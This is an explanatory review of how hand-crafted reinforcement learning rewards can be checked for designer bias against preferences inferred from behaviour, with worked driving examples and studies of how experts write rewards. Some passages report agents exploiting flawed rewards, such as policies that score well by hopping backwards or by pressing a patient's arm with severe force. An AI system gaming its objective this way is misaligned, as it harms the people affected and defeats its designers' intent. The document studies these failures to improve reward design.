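# Checking hand-crafted reward functions for designer bias against preferences inferred from behaviour

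## Hand-made rewards, inferred preferences and the idea of comparing them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by a number that scores each step. An engineer usually writes the rule that produces this number. For a self-driving car, the rule might add a point for every metre of progress, subtract a thousand for a collision and subtract a little for hard braking. Each figure is a judgment about what matters and how much. If the engineer's judgment differs from that of the passengers, pedestrians and regulators affected by the car, the difference will shape how the car learns to drive. One proposed safeguard is to estimate the trade-offs people seem to hold, based on what they do or choose, and compare these with the written rule before anyone deploys the system.

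### Rewards, returns and weights

Engineers call such a rule a reward function. It takes a situation, an action and the situation that follows, and outputs a number. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of situations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. (Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with delay.) A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward function therefore ranks all possible policies before any learning starts. Even perfect learning would not correct a flaw in that ranking, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues stress in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critique of reward functions for self-driving cars.

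Most real tasks have more than one objective. A dam operator wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but storing water for the summer raises the lake level and therefore the flood risk. Designers usually combine such objectives into one reward by multiplying each by a number, called a scalarization weight, and adding the results. With two objectives and weights that add up to 1, a single number w describes the trade-off. For example, speed could have weight w and safety 1 − w.

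In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) use the example of the dam to describe how engineers choose the weights. The engineers assign rewards and penalties to events, train the system, watch it, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. They try only a few of the possible weightings and stop at a tolerable one, which may be far from the best. The results are also hard to control, since doubling the reward for power output need not double the power. Hayes and colleagues object most strongly that an engineer who fixes the weights is guessing at the preferences of the actual decision maker, which for a reservoir may be a government. They do not want engineers to have that authority in decisions of any importance.

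Asking the decision maker for a number does little to help. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but cannot tell whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8. A small error in a weight sometimes leads to a very different policy.

### Three policies and one weight

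Suppose training could produce three driving policies, whose scores for speed and safety are A = (10, 2), B = (7, 7) and C = (2, 9). If the reward puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, A is worth 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, B is worth 7 whatever the weight, and C is worth 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.6 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
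| A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

B beats C when w is above 2/7 (about 0.29) and beats A when w is below 5/8 (0.625). A designer who sets w to 0.7 gets A, the fast and rather dangerous policy. If the people who will ride in the car consistently choose B, their weight lies between 2/7 and 5/8, so 0.7 is wrong for them. Their choice of B doesn't show whether their weight is 0.3 or 0.6. Lu and colleagues allow for this when they score their own method. Where they know the full set of best policies, they count an inferred weight as correct if it falls anywhere in the range that makes the right policy best.

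The leftover uncertainty is harmless while A, B and C are the only options, but it matters if a fourth policy D = (9, 5) becomes possible, perhaps because the car moves to a city with wider roads. At w = 0.6, D is worth 7.4 and displaces B, but at w = 0.3 it is worth 6.2 and does not.

An easy way to learn more without waiting for D is to ask people what they would take if B were unavailable. A beats C when w is above 7/15, about 0.47, so people with w = 0.6 would choose A and people with w = 0.3 would choose C. A record of behaviour doesn't show this because it contains only people's first choices.

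### From behaviour to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual problem backwards: given some behaviour, estimate the reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate it to the notion of revealed preferences in economics and psychology. The difference is that work on eliciting preferences mostly deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning handles long sequences of them. Researchers call the recorded behaviour a demonstration. To get from a demonstration to a preference they need a behavioural model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. Perfect optimality is the simplest such model, but under it one clumsy lane change could rule out every sensible weight. Many methods therefore assume a noisily rational person, who usually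 follows a good trajectory, sometimes a slightly worse one and very rarely a terrible one:

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tau')\big)}$$

Here τ is a trajectory, φ(τ) lists how much of each objective it achieves, and w·φ(τ) is the weighted sum of those amounts. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory the person could have followed. β measures how consistently the person chooses well. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become more likely to choose a trajectory with the highest weighted sum.

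*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula without β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, and finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The search starts from a guess at the weights and calculates how much speed and safety a person with those weights would achieve on average. If the demonstrators were slower than predicted, it lowers the weight on speed. It repeats this until the predicted and observed averages agree.

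With β = 1, people whose weight is 0.3 would choose B about half the time, C 46% of the time and A 4%. People whose weight is 0.6 would also choose B about half the time, but A 42% and C 6%. So an analyst can tell the two groups apart by which option they choose when they stray from B, their best option. But this distinction depends entirely on the assumption that people stray in exactly the pattern the formula gives.

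Real people also depart from noisy optimality in systematic ways. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give risk aversion and short-sightedness as examples. Suppose riders have a considered weight of 0.6 but an exaggerated fear of rare accidents. They would choose C more often, and the fitted weight would come out too low. A designer who had written 0.6 would then see a gap between the reward and the riders' inferred preferences, but the error would be in the estimate. Better data would not always help, because some differences between reward functions provably have no effect on behaviour.

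Pairwise choices are the other common source of evidence. People who could never put a number on a drive can often say which of two drives was better. The standard model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)]\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, and R is the return. The probability is 50% when the returns are equal and approaches 0 or 100% as the gap between them widens. This is the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1 and only two trajectories to choose from. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several people with conflicting preferences, puts explicit weights in the formula, so that each answer is evidence about a trade-off. In the driving example, a person at w =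 0.3 would prefer B to A 93% of the time, and a person at 0.6 would do so 55% of the time. Someone who shared the designer's 0.7 would still choose B 35% of the time, so a single vote for B is weak evidence against the designer's weight, while a lopsided majority for B over many votes is strong evidence.

The formula does not fit every pair. A person may be unable to rank a fast drive against a safe one, yet not consider them equally good. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) call such pairs incomparable and note that researchers commonly discard them. They propose accepting "incomparable" as an answer and treating it as a sign of where the objectives conflict. Discarding these pairs is a particular concern in an audit of trade-offs. A choice between two drives gives no information about w if one is both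 faster and safer, and people may decline to rank the pairs that would be informative.

### What counts as designer bias

Designer bias occurs when a reward's trade-offs differ systematically from those of the people it should serve because of the designer's assumptions or habits. This definition covers four different things, and inferred preferences expose some of them better than others.

The simplest form of designer bias is a mistaken weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an experimental study of faulty rewards, uses the term misweighting for cases where the written reward and the true one contain the same objectives but give them different relative importance. The designer's 0.7 is an example. Weights inferred from behaviour can reveal the error if it is large enough to change what people would choose.

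An omitted outcome is harder to find. As Knox and colleagues note, leaving an outcome out of a reward implies indifference to it. A car with a reward for progress and none for comfort may accelerate and brake in ways its passengers hate. If the analyst infers weights only for the objectives the designer listed, comfort has no weight in either reward, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. The omission can also look like a mistaken weight. If gentle drives are also safer, passengers who choose them to avoid nausea will seem to care a great deal about safety. Judgments about whole trajectories are better at revealing omissions, because people react to everything they see in the drive, including what the designer left out.

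A reward can also omit part of an outcome by measuring it in some places and not in others. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* gives the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion into local streets, a problem that a survey of highway drivers would not reveal.

Designers also build their beliefs about how a task should be done into the reward function. A penalty for changing lanes encodes the belief that good drivers stay in their lane, and Knox and colleagues observe that it would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Such terms often begin as reward shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning rather than measure success. Knox and colleagues' rule of thumb for avoiding reward shaping is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

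Even a slight reward for an intermediate stage can do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a toy problem in which the final goal carries a large reward, but pursuing it commits the system to very long spells in an ordinary state. The slight reward is then enough to make staying at the intermediate stage the best policy.

People who compare finished trajectories will usually catch this kind of belief, since few would prefer a trajectory in which the car stays in its lane but hits someone. Demonstrations are less likely to expose it, because careful drivers mostly keep to the middle of the lane. An analyst who lists lane position among the objectives may well conclude that these drivers value it for its own sake.

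The remaining case is a deliberate value choice that others reject. A taxi company might knowingly choose w = 0.7 because faster trips earn more. A comparison with riders' choices will show a real gap, but the gap is a disagreement about whose preferences should count, not an error that data could correct. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, nearby residents and others as stakeholders in a driving reward, and they expect the weight of each party's interests to vary with the vehicle and its context.

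Pooling these parties' preferences can produce an answer that suits none of them. If half the public has a weight of 0.2 and chooses C, and the other half has a weight of 0.8 and chooses A, B scores highest under the average weight of 0.5. The 2026 method of Shah and colleagues guards against this by sorting demonstrations into groups and fitting separate weights to each.

### The check, step by step

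As a procedure the comparison has six steps.

1. The designer writes the reward and records the objectives, the weights, the discount factor and the reason for each.
2. The auditor gathers behaviour or pairwise choices from people the system will serve. The cases need to include some on which plausible weights disagree, such as A against C. Pairs in which one option is better on every count are useless for this purpose.
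3. The auditor picks a behavioural model, fits the weights and reports the whole range that the data allow. In the driving example that range is 2/7 to 5/8, and a single figure of 0.45 would hide most of what the choices leave open.
4. The auditor compares the written reward with the inferred preferences.
5. Designer and auditor look for the cause of any gap: one of the four kinds of bias (a mistaken weight, an omitted outcome, a belief about how the task should be done, or a deliberate value choice), a bad behavioural model, an unrepresentative group of people, or chance.
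6. The designer revises the reward, or defends it, and the cycle starts again with the behaviour that the revised reward produces.

The fourth step involves an implicit choice about what to compare, since two definitions of a misspecified reward are in use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering of outcomes under the true objective. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, count it as misspecified only if the best policy under the written reward does worse on the true objective than the best policy available.

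The policy test and the ordering test can disagree. With the designer at 0.6 and the riders at 0.3, both rank B first, so the designer's reward passes the policy test. It fails the ordering test because it ranks A above C, while the riders rank C above A. Which result is more useful depends on how far the auditor trusts the list of options to stay the same. Adding policy D would have turned the difference in ordering into a difference in behaviour.

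Comparing raw weights is the least informative option, because weights of 0.3 and 0.6 lead to the same recommended car, while the closer weights of 0.6 and 0.7 lead to different ones.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is an existing measure of agreement between orderings. It takes pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked, ranks the same pairs by return, and counts agreements and disagreements. Leaving ties aside, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The designer's 0.7 orders the three policies A, B, C. Against riders at 0.6, who rank them B, A, C, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Against riders at 0.3, who rank them B, C, A, it is about −0.33. The coefficient thus distinguishes two groups that have the same favourite policy. Because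 it uses no fitted weights, the auditor doesn't need a behavioural model, but the coefficient also gives no indication, for the fifth step, of which objective is responsible for a disagreement.

### Who has proposed it

There are few explicit proposals to check designers against inferred preferences, and the clearest compare rankings without inferring weights. Knox and colleagues include this comparison among eight sanity checks for reward functions. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the better one should have the higher return, and any pair that breaks this rule reveals a flaw. They distinguish this from learning a reward from people's preferences, because they use the preferences only to test the hand-written reward, not to replace it. They also reported finding no earlier research on measuring how well a reward function conforms to stakeholders' interests.

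Work on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient addresses that gap. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* most directly states the aim of measuring how common and how serious misalignment is in hand-designed rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops the coefficient as a tool for practitioners, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them.

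Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come nearest to the full cycle. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a written reward and trains a policy on it. It then collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. The method tries to leave the reward unchanged on pairs it ranks correctly and learns a correction for the rest. The correction favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one, on the assumption that designers more often reward too much than too little. The cycle then repeats. The purpose is to get a better policy with fewer preference labels than learning from scratch would need, so the correction goes straight into the reward without anyone having to explain the gap, and it would remove a deliberate value choice just as it would a mistake. The preferences in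 their experiments come from a simulated Bradley-Terry chooser.

Older and related research has other aims. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Because the evidence is the reward itself, the method can recover intentions that the designer expressed badly, but it cannot recover what anyone else wants.

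Hayes and colleagues object to engineers' guesses, but they propose computing a set of policies with different trade-offs and letting the decision makers choose, rather than auditing the guesses. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had already described the same approach for cases where nobody can specify the weights.

The third step uses methods for inferring weights from demonstrations, and research on these methods has mostly focused on users or rivals. Lu and colleagues want more user-friendly systems and mention modelling opponents. Lu (2023), in *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, planned to give one artificial agent an advantage by letting it infer another's weights. The 2024 paper used demonstrations from trained agents whose weights the researchers had set, and left real human demonstrations for future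 work.

Knox and colleagues see another obstacle to using inferred preferences as the standard. There is no obvious way to check a learned reward unless someone already knows the correct one, and for driving nobody does. They therefore recommend putting learned rewards through the same sanity checks as hand-written ones.

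## Reviews and experiments on how designers write rewards

Checking hand-written rewards is worth the effort only if designers often get the trade-offs wrong. Much of the evidence that they do comes from driving. Knox and colleagues gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They took every paper they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten gave its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions in full, so they had to write to the authors for the missing details.

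### Shaping in published driving rewards

Thirteen of the 19 rewards included reward shaping, and another two arguably did. Various rewards penalised the car for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the wheel or having its turn signal on. One gave half a point for every car overtaken. Passengers may like some of these habits, but mostly because they help make the trip safe and quick.

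Shaping need not distort anything. A designer can give every situation s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and pay the system for changes in that score:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), a car that drives in a circle loses on one part of the loop exactly what it gains on the rest, so it gains nothing overall by circling. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) credits this formula with the first guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A plain bonus does not have this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus for every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task.

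Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for real outcomes or argued that it was safe. Only one discussed a drawback. Its reward encouraged the racing car to stick to the middle of the track, so the car missed the best line. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the count of 13 involves some judgment. One of the two borderline rewards favours the right-hand lane, which is the law in some US states and only a habit in others.

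### A crash against a parked car

To test the rewards by preference ordering, Knox and colleagues needed a pair of trajectories that everyone ranks the same way. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions were impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

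The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points when the car moves fully out of its lane and 0.00002 points when the car is a total wreck. A car that crashes at 60 km/h halfway through a 1 km trip gets 500 points for progress and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving the lane and almost nothing for the wreck. Its return is 501, compared with 0 for a car that stays parked.

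A completed trip would have earned 1,003, so a flawless driver trained on this reward would still avoid crashing. The low penalty matters for a car that makes mistakes and has to weigh speed or distance against risk. Two of the seven cases are weaker than the rest. One reward comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The other is for highway driving at 40 km/h or more, where stopping would be dangerous, so Knox and colleagues had to assume that the car could decline to set out. Without these two, the count is five out of seven.

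### Kilometres per crash

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage far too much risk. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a reward with returns of 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which is the right order. But a car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours driving it over leaving it parked.

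The test by indifference point finds how dangerous the car must be before the reward favours leaving it parked. It looks for the probability p of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{completed}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

G stands for the return. To turn p into a distance, Knox and colleagues count p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash, add the half trip before the crash, and multiply by the length of a trip:

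$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)\times \text{trip length}$$

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per km on a 10 km trip and subtracts 60 for a collision. Completing the trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 50 − 60 = −10. The reward passes the ordering test because it ranks crashing below staying parked and staying parked below completing the trip. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when 0 = 100p − 10(1 − p). This gives p = 1/11, or one completed trip for every ten crashes. At that rate, the car drives an average of (0.1 + 0.5) × 10 = 6 km per crash. A car that crashes every 7 km on average therefore has a higher expected reward for driving than for staying parked.

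In this example, the car earns 10 points per km between crashes, so the distance per crash at which driving breaks even is the penalty divided by 10. A 60-point penalty breaks even at 6 km. If a regulator demands 800,000 km per collision, the penalty has to be 8,000,000 points. The table also includes the two published rewards that passed the ordering test.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip | p | Km per crash |
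|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, penalty of 60 | −10 | 0 | 100 | 0.091 | 6 |
| Example, penalty of 8,000,000 | −7,999,950 | 0 | 100 | 0.9999875 | 800,000 |
| Published reward for intersections with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 | 0.11 |
| Published reward for driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.962 | 1.02 |

(For the crowd-driving reward, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71. The reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure produces their published p.)

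The reward for intersections breaks even at one crash every 110 metres. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the crowd-driving reward, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at 2,000 times the drunk drivers' estimated rate.

These distances depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths. Knox and colleagues invite readers to change these assumptions and expect the overall result to hold, which is plausible given a factor of 2,000. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Knox's slides show that at ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value and one 69 seconds ahead keeps a thousandth. The distances therefore describe the rewards as written, and a car trained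 with heavy discounting might behave quite differently.

### The objection to large penalties

A designer could defend a low collision penalty as a practical necessity. An untrained car crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is millions of points, the algorithm will correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough to drive. The car will then stay still and never get the practice it needs.

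Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can use shaping openly and rigorously. For example, the penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the car improves, so that no shaping remains at the end. They also think the defence is flawed because how large a penalty can be before it discourages driving altogether depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty chosen to keep a beginner moving will therefore be too low later, whereas the reward is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change as the driver improves.

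This is a good argument for keeping the true penalty and the training penalty apart. Experiments would have to show whether a car can learn to drive under a penalty of millions, and Knox and colleagues leave that to future work. One technical obstacle, mentioned in Knox's slides, is that some algorithms clip rewards. If an algorithm limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 becomes the same size as a bonus of 1 for arriving.

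A more basic limit of the review as a check on designer bias is that it doesn't infer anyone's preferences. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. They are surely right, but a comparison on which everyone agrees can expose only gross errors. The human crash rates they use come closer to a measured preference. American society lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so its tolerance for risk presumably lies between the crash rates of 16-year-olds and drunk drivers. These bounds, which Knox and colleagues call very rough, are enough to reject a reward function under which a crash every 6 km is acceptable, but not to determine whether a city's residents would want 100,000 km per crash or 800,000.

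### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned the weights or the terms by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this practice was almost as common outside driving. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward that way.

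A reward tuned this way may overfit to the algorithm the designer was using. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* later used to study the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and dropped the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196 rewards.

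They trained an agent ten times with each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the agent spent free of hunger. Then they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. For 107 rewards written by experts, agreement between different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of those rewards scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

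The scores sum performance over the whole of training, so a reward that only slows learning scores badly. Two rewards with very different scores may still have the same best final behaviour. Even so, the result complicates an audit. A designer may have set the weight on speed to 0.7 because a particular algorithm learned badly with 0.6. If the weight inferred from riders' behaviour is 0.4, the gap is real, but it doesn't reflect the designer's view of how much speed matters.

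### What experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to design a reward for Hungry-Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and the ten whose agents did best would earn a bonus.

The reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water lay. 83% of the rewards made the correct policy optimal when the two were in adjacent corners, but 53% of the experts failed to encode the task for opposite corners. Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each reward and discount factor directly, so this result doesn't depend on how well an agent learned.

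They also report that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards, meaning 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. But the criterion is fairly lenient, because a participant counted as overfitting if any discarded reward clearly beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms, even one the participant had never used. Participants tried about four rewards each, so each had about nine comparisons that could count as overfitting.

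The recordings show that the invalid rewards came from treating the reward as a rating of how good each state is, which most participants (83%) did. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and gave them 1 and −1. Being only hungry got 0.3, and being only thirsty got −0.35. These values are sensible as ratings of states, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

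A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The walk there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points. If the agent arrives without getting thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps and earn about 10 points. Then it has to walk back hungry and thirsty, and loses 9 points. The whole trip takes about 28 steps and earns less than 4 points, while 28 steps at the water can earn up to 8.4. The rating doesn't account for how long the agent spends in each state.

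Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water and collect it. But the reward function this participant submitted gave 0.5 for that state.

One of the published driving rewards reviewed by Knox and colleagues seems to come from the same thinking. The car loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 100 points for every step that it overlaps the oncoming lane. There are ten steps per second, so the car loses ten times as many points for a second across the line as for hitting a pedestrian. It also earns 600 points per second at 60 km/h, so it makes up the collision penalty in a sixth of a second.

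Nearly all the experts (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain goal. In an earlier study, *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) asked three experienced programmers and 48 computer science students to speed up learning in a simple soccer game, a pursuit game and a version of Mario. Reward shaping also seemed to be the most natural technique for most of them.

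Booth and colleagues studied a single toy task and told the participants what the goal was. This makes the errors easy to identify, but they are all errors in expressing a known goal as a reward function, so the experiment can't show whether designers misjudge what other people want. It does suggest that when an audit finds a gap between the hand-crafted reward and the inferred preferences, an early check should be whether the designer may share the users' values but have miscalculated the rewards.

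Some of these errors may come from making one reward fit many situations at once. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants used sliders to set reward weights for a set of grid worlds. In one condition they looked for a single reward that worked in all of them. In the other they designed a separate reward for each world, and an algorithm based on inverse reward design combined the results. Separate design took less time and produced behaviour closer to the best possible.

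### Language models as designers

Language models now do some of this trial and error. A program prompts the model for several reward functions, trains a policy with each, then gives the model the results and prompts it for revisions. These rewards often score far better than human-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods with matched training budgets and then tested 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the model.

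High scores did not guarantee sensible behaviour. Two authors rated videos of the trained policies. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Training might have found unusual solutions, so the researchers also scripted two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. This is in effect a preference-ordering test, and in this case the benchmark's own reward failed it.

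In another case, a simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On that set of care tasks, raters' judgments of whether the robot had succeeded correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36, against 0.78 on a set of simpler manipulation tasks). Contact force is hard to see on video, and people who rank videos cannot object to harm they don't see, so preferences gathered this way would leave out the same harm as the reward.

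The study is small, and its raters were also its authors. They agreed well on whether a policy had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54).

### Goals and scores from non-experts

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can write rewards. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a machine stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They described each behaviour as a goal, by picking the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts held. A reward counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

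The participants got 47% of the rewards right and only 18% of the goals. They usually got goals wrong by including facts that had been true only along the way, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase, when it had put the suitcase down by the end. Rani and colleagues made new videos that highlighted facts as they became false, and five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In another version, 15 people scored facts without actions in the suitcase task alone, and the two methods tied at 67%.

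Participants nevertheless preferred goals by a wide margin. Rewards took about 1.8 times as long and felt harder. A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour from a finished specification about equally well with goals (93%) and rewards (91%).

The non-experts' 47% is not comparable with the equal share of experts who succeeded in Hungry-Thirsty, because the tasks differed. Nothing in the suitcase, block and car tasks was random, and a reward had to reproduce only one behaviour in one setting. In Hungry-Thirsty, a reward had to work in 12 layouts, and the agent became thirsty at random. More than a third of the non-experts' rewards were correct but contained more scores than the behaviour required. The extra scores do no harm in the setting of the video but, like shaping, may matter in other settings.

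The experiment also bears on inferred preferences, because the participants inferred aims from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does, and often mistook an intermediate step for part of the aim. An analyst would make the same mistake by concluding that careful drivers value their lane position for its own sake.

### Errors in setting weights

Unlike most reinforcement learning researchers, Hu and colleagues name "human cognitive bias" as a reason why shaping rewards go wrong. In the video game Doom, for example, a designer has to assign numbers to picking up objects, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. The designer has no instructions for choosing these numbers and may not be good at the game. Hu and colleagues assume this bias exists but do not measure it. They multiply the shaping reward by a factor that varies with the situation, and learn the factor that most increases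 the true reward. In tests on simulated control tasks, the method learned to ignore unhelpful shaping rewards and sometimes to reverse them. It requires an unbiased true reward, so it would not correct a wrong trade-off between speed and safety in that reward.

Decision analysts have measured biases in weights directly. They usually rescale each attribute so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, so the right weight depends on the range between them. Suppose a questionnaire offers trips of 20 to 30 minutes with a collision risk of 1 to 2 in 100,000, and a respondent gives time and risk equal weight. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 then counts as much as 10 minutes. If the trips range from 20 to 40 minutes instead, equal weights make the same extra risk count as much as 20 minutes. To keep the original trade-off, the respondent has to double the weight on time relative to the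 weight on risk.

People mostly fail to adjust an attribute's weight to its range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two ways of obtaining weights and found that people adjusted them too little with both. The error was larger when people stated ratios of importance directly than when a regression derived the weights from their judgments. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range at all. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, published results run from about 0.07 to 0.78. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) surveys this and other errors in weight judgments.

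Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested a more charitable reading, that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when an experimenter adds or removes a few options. If so, weights based on people's own intuitive ranges should be better than weights based on ranges the experimenter imposes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* compared the two and found no advantage for weights based on intuitive ranges.

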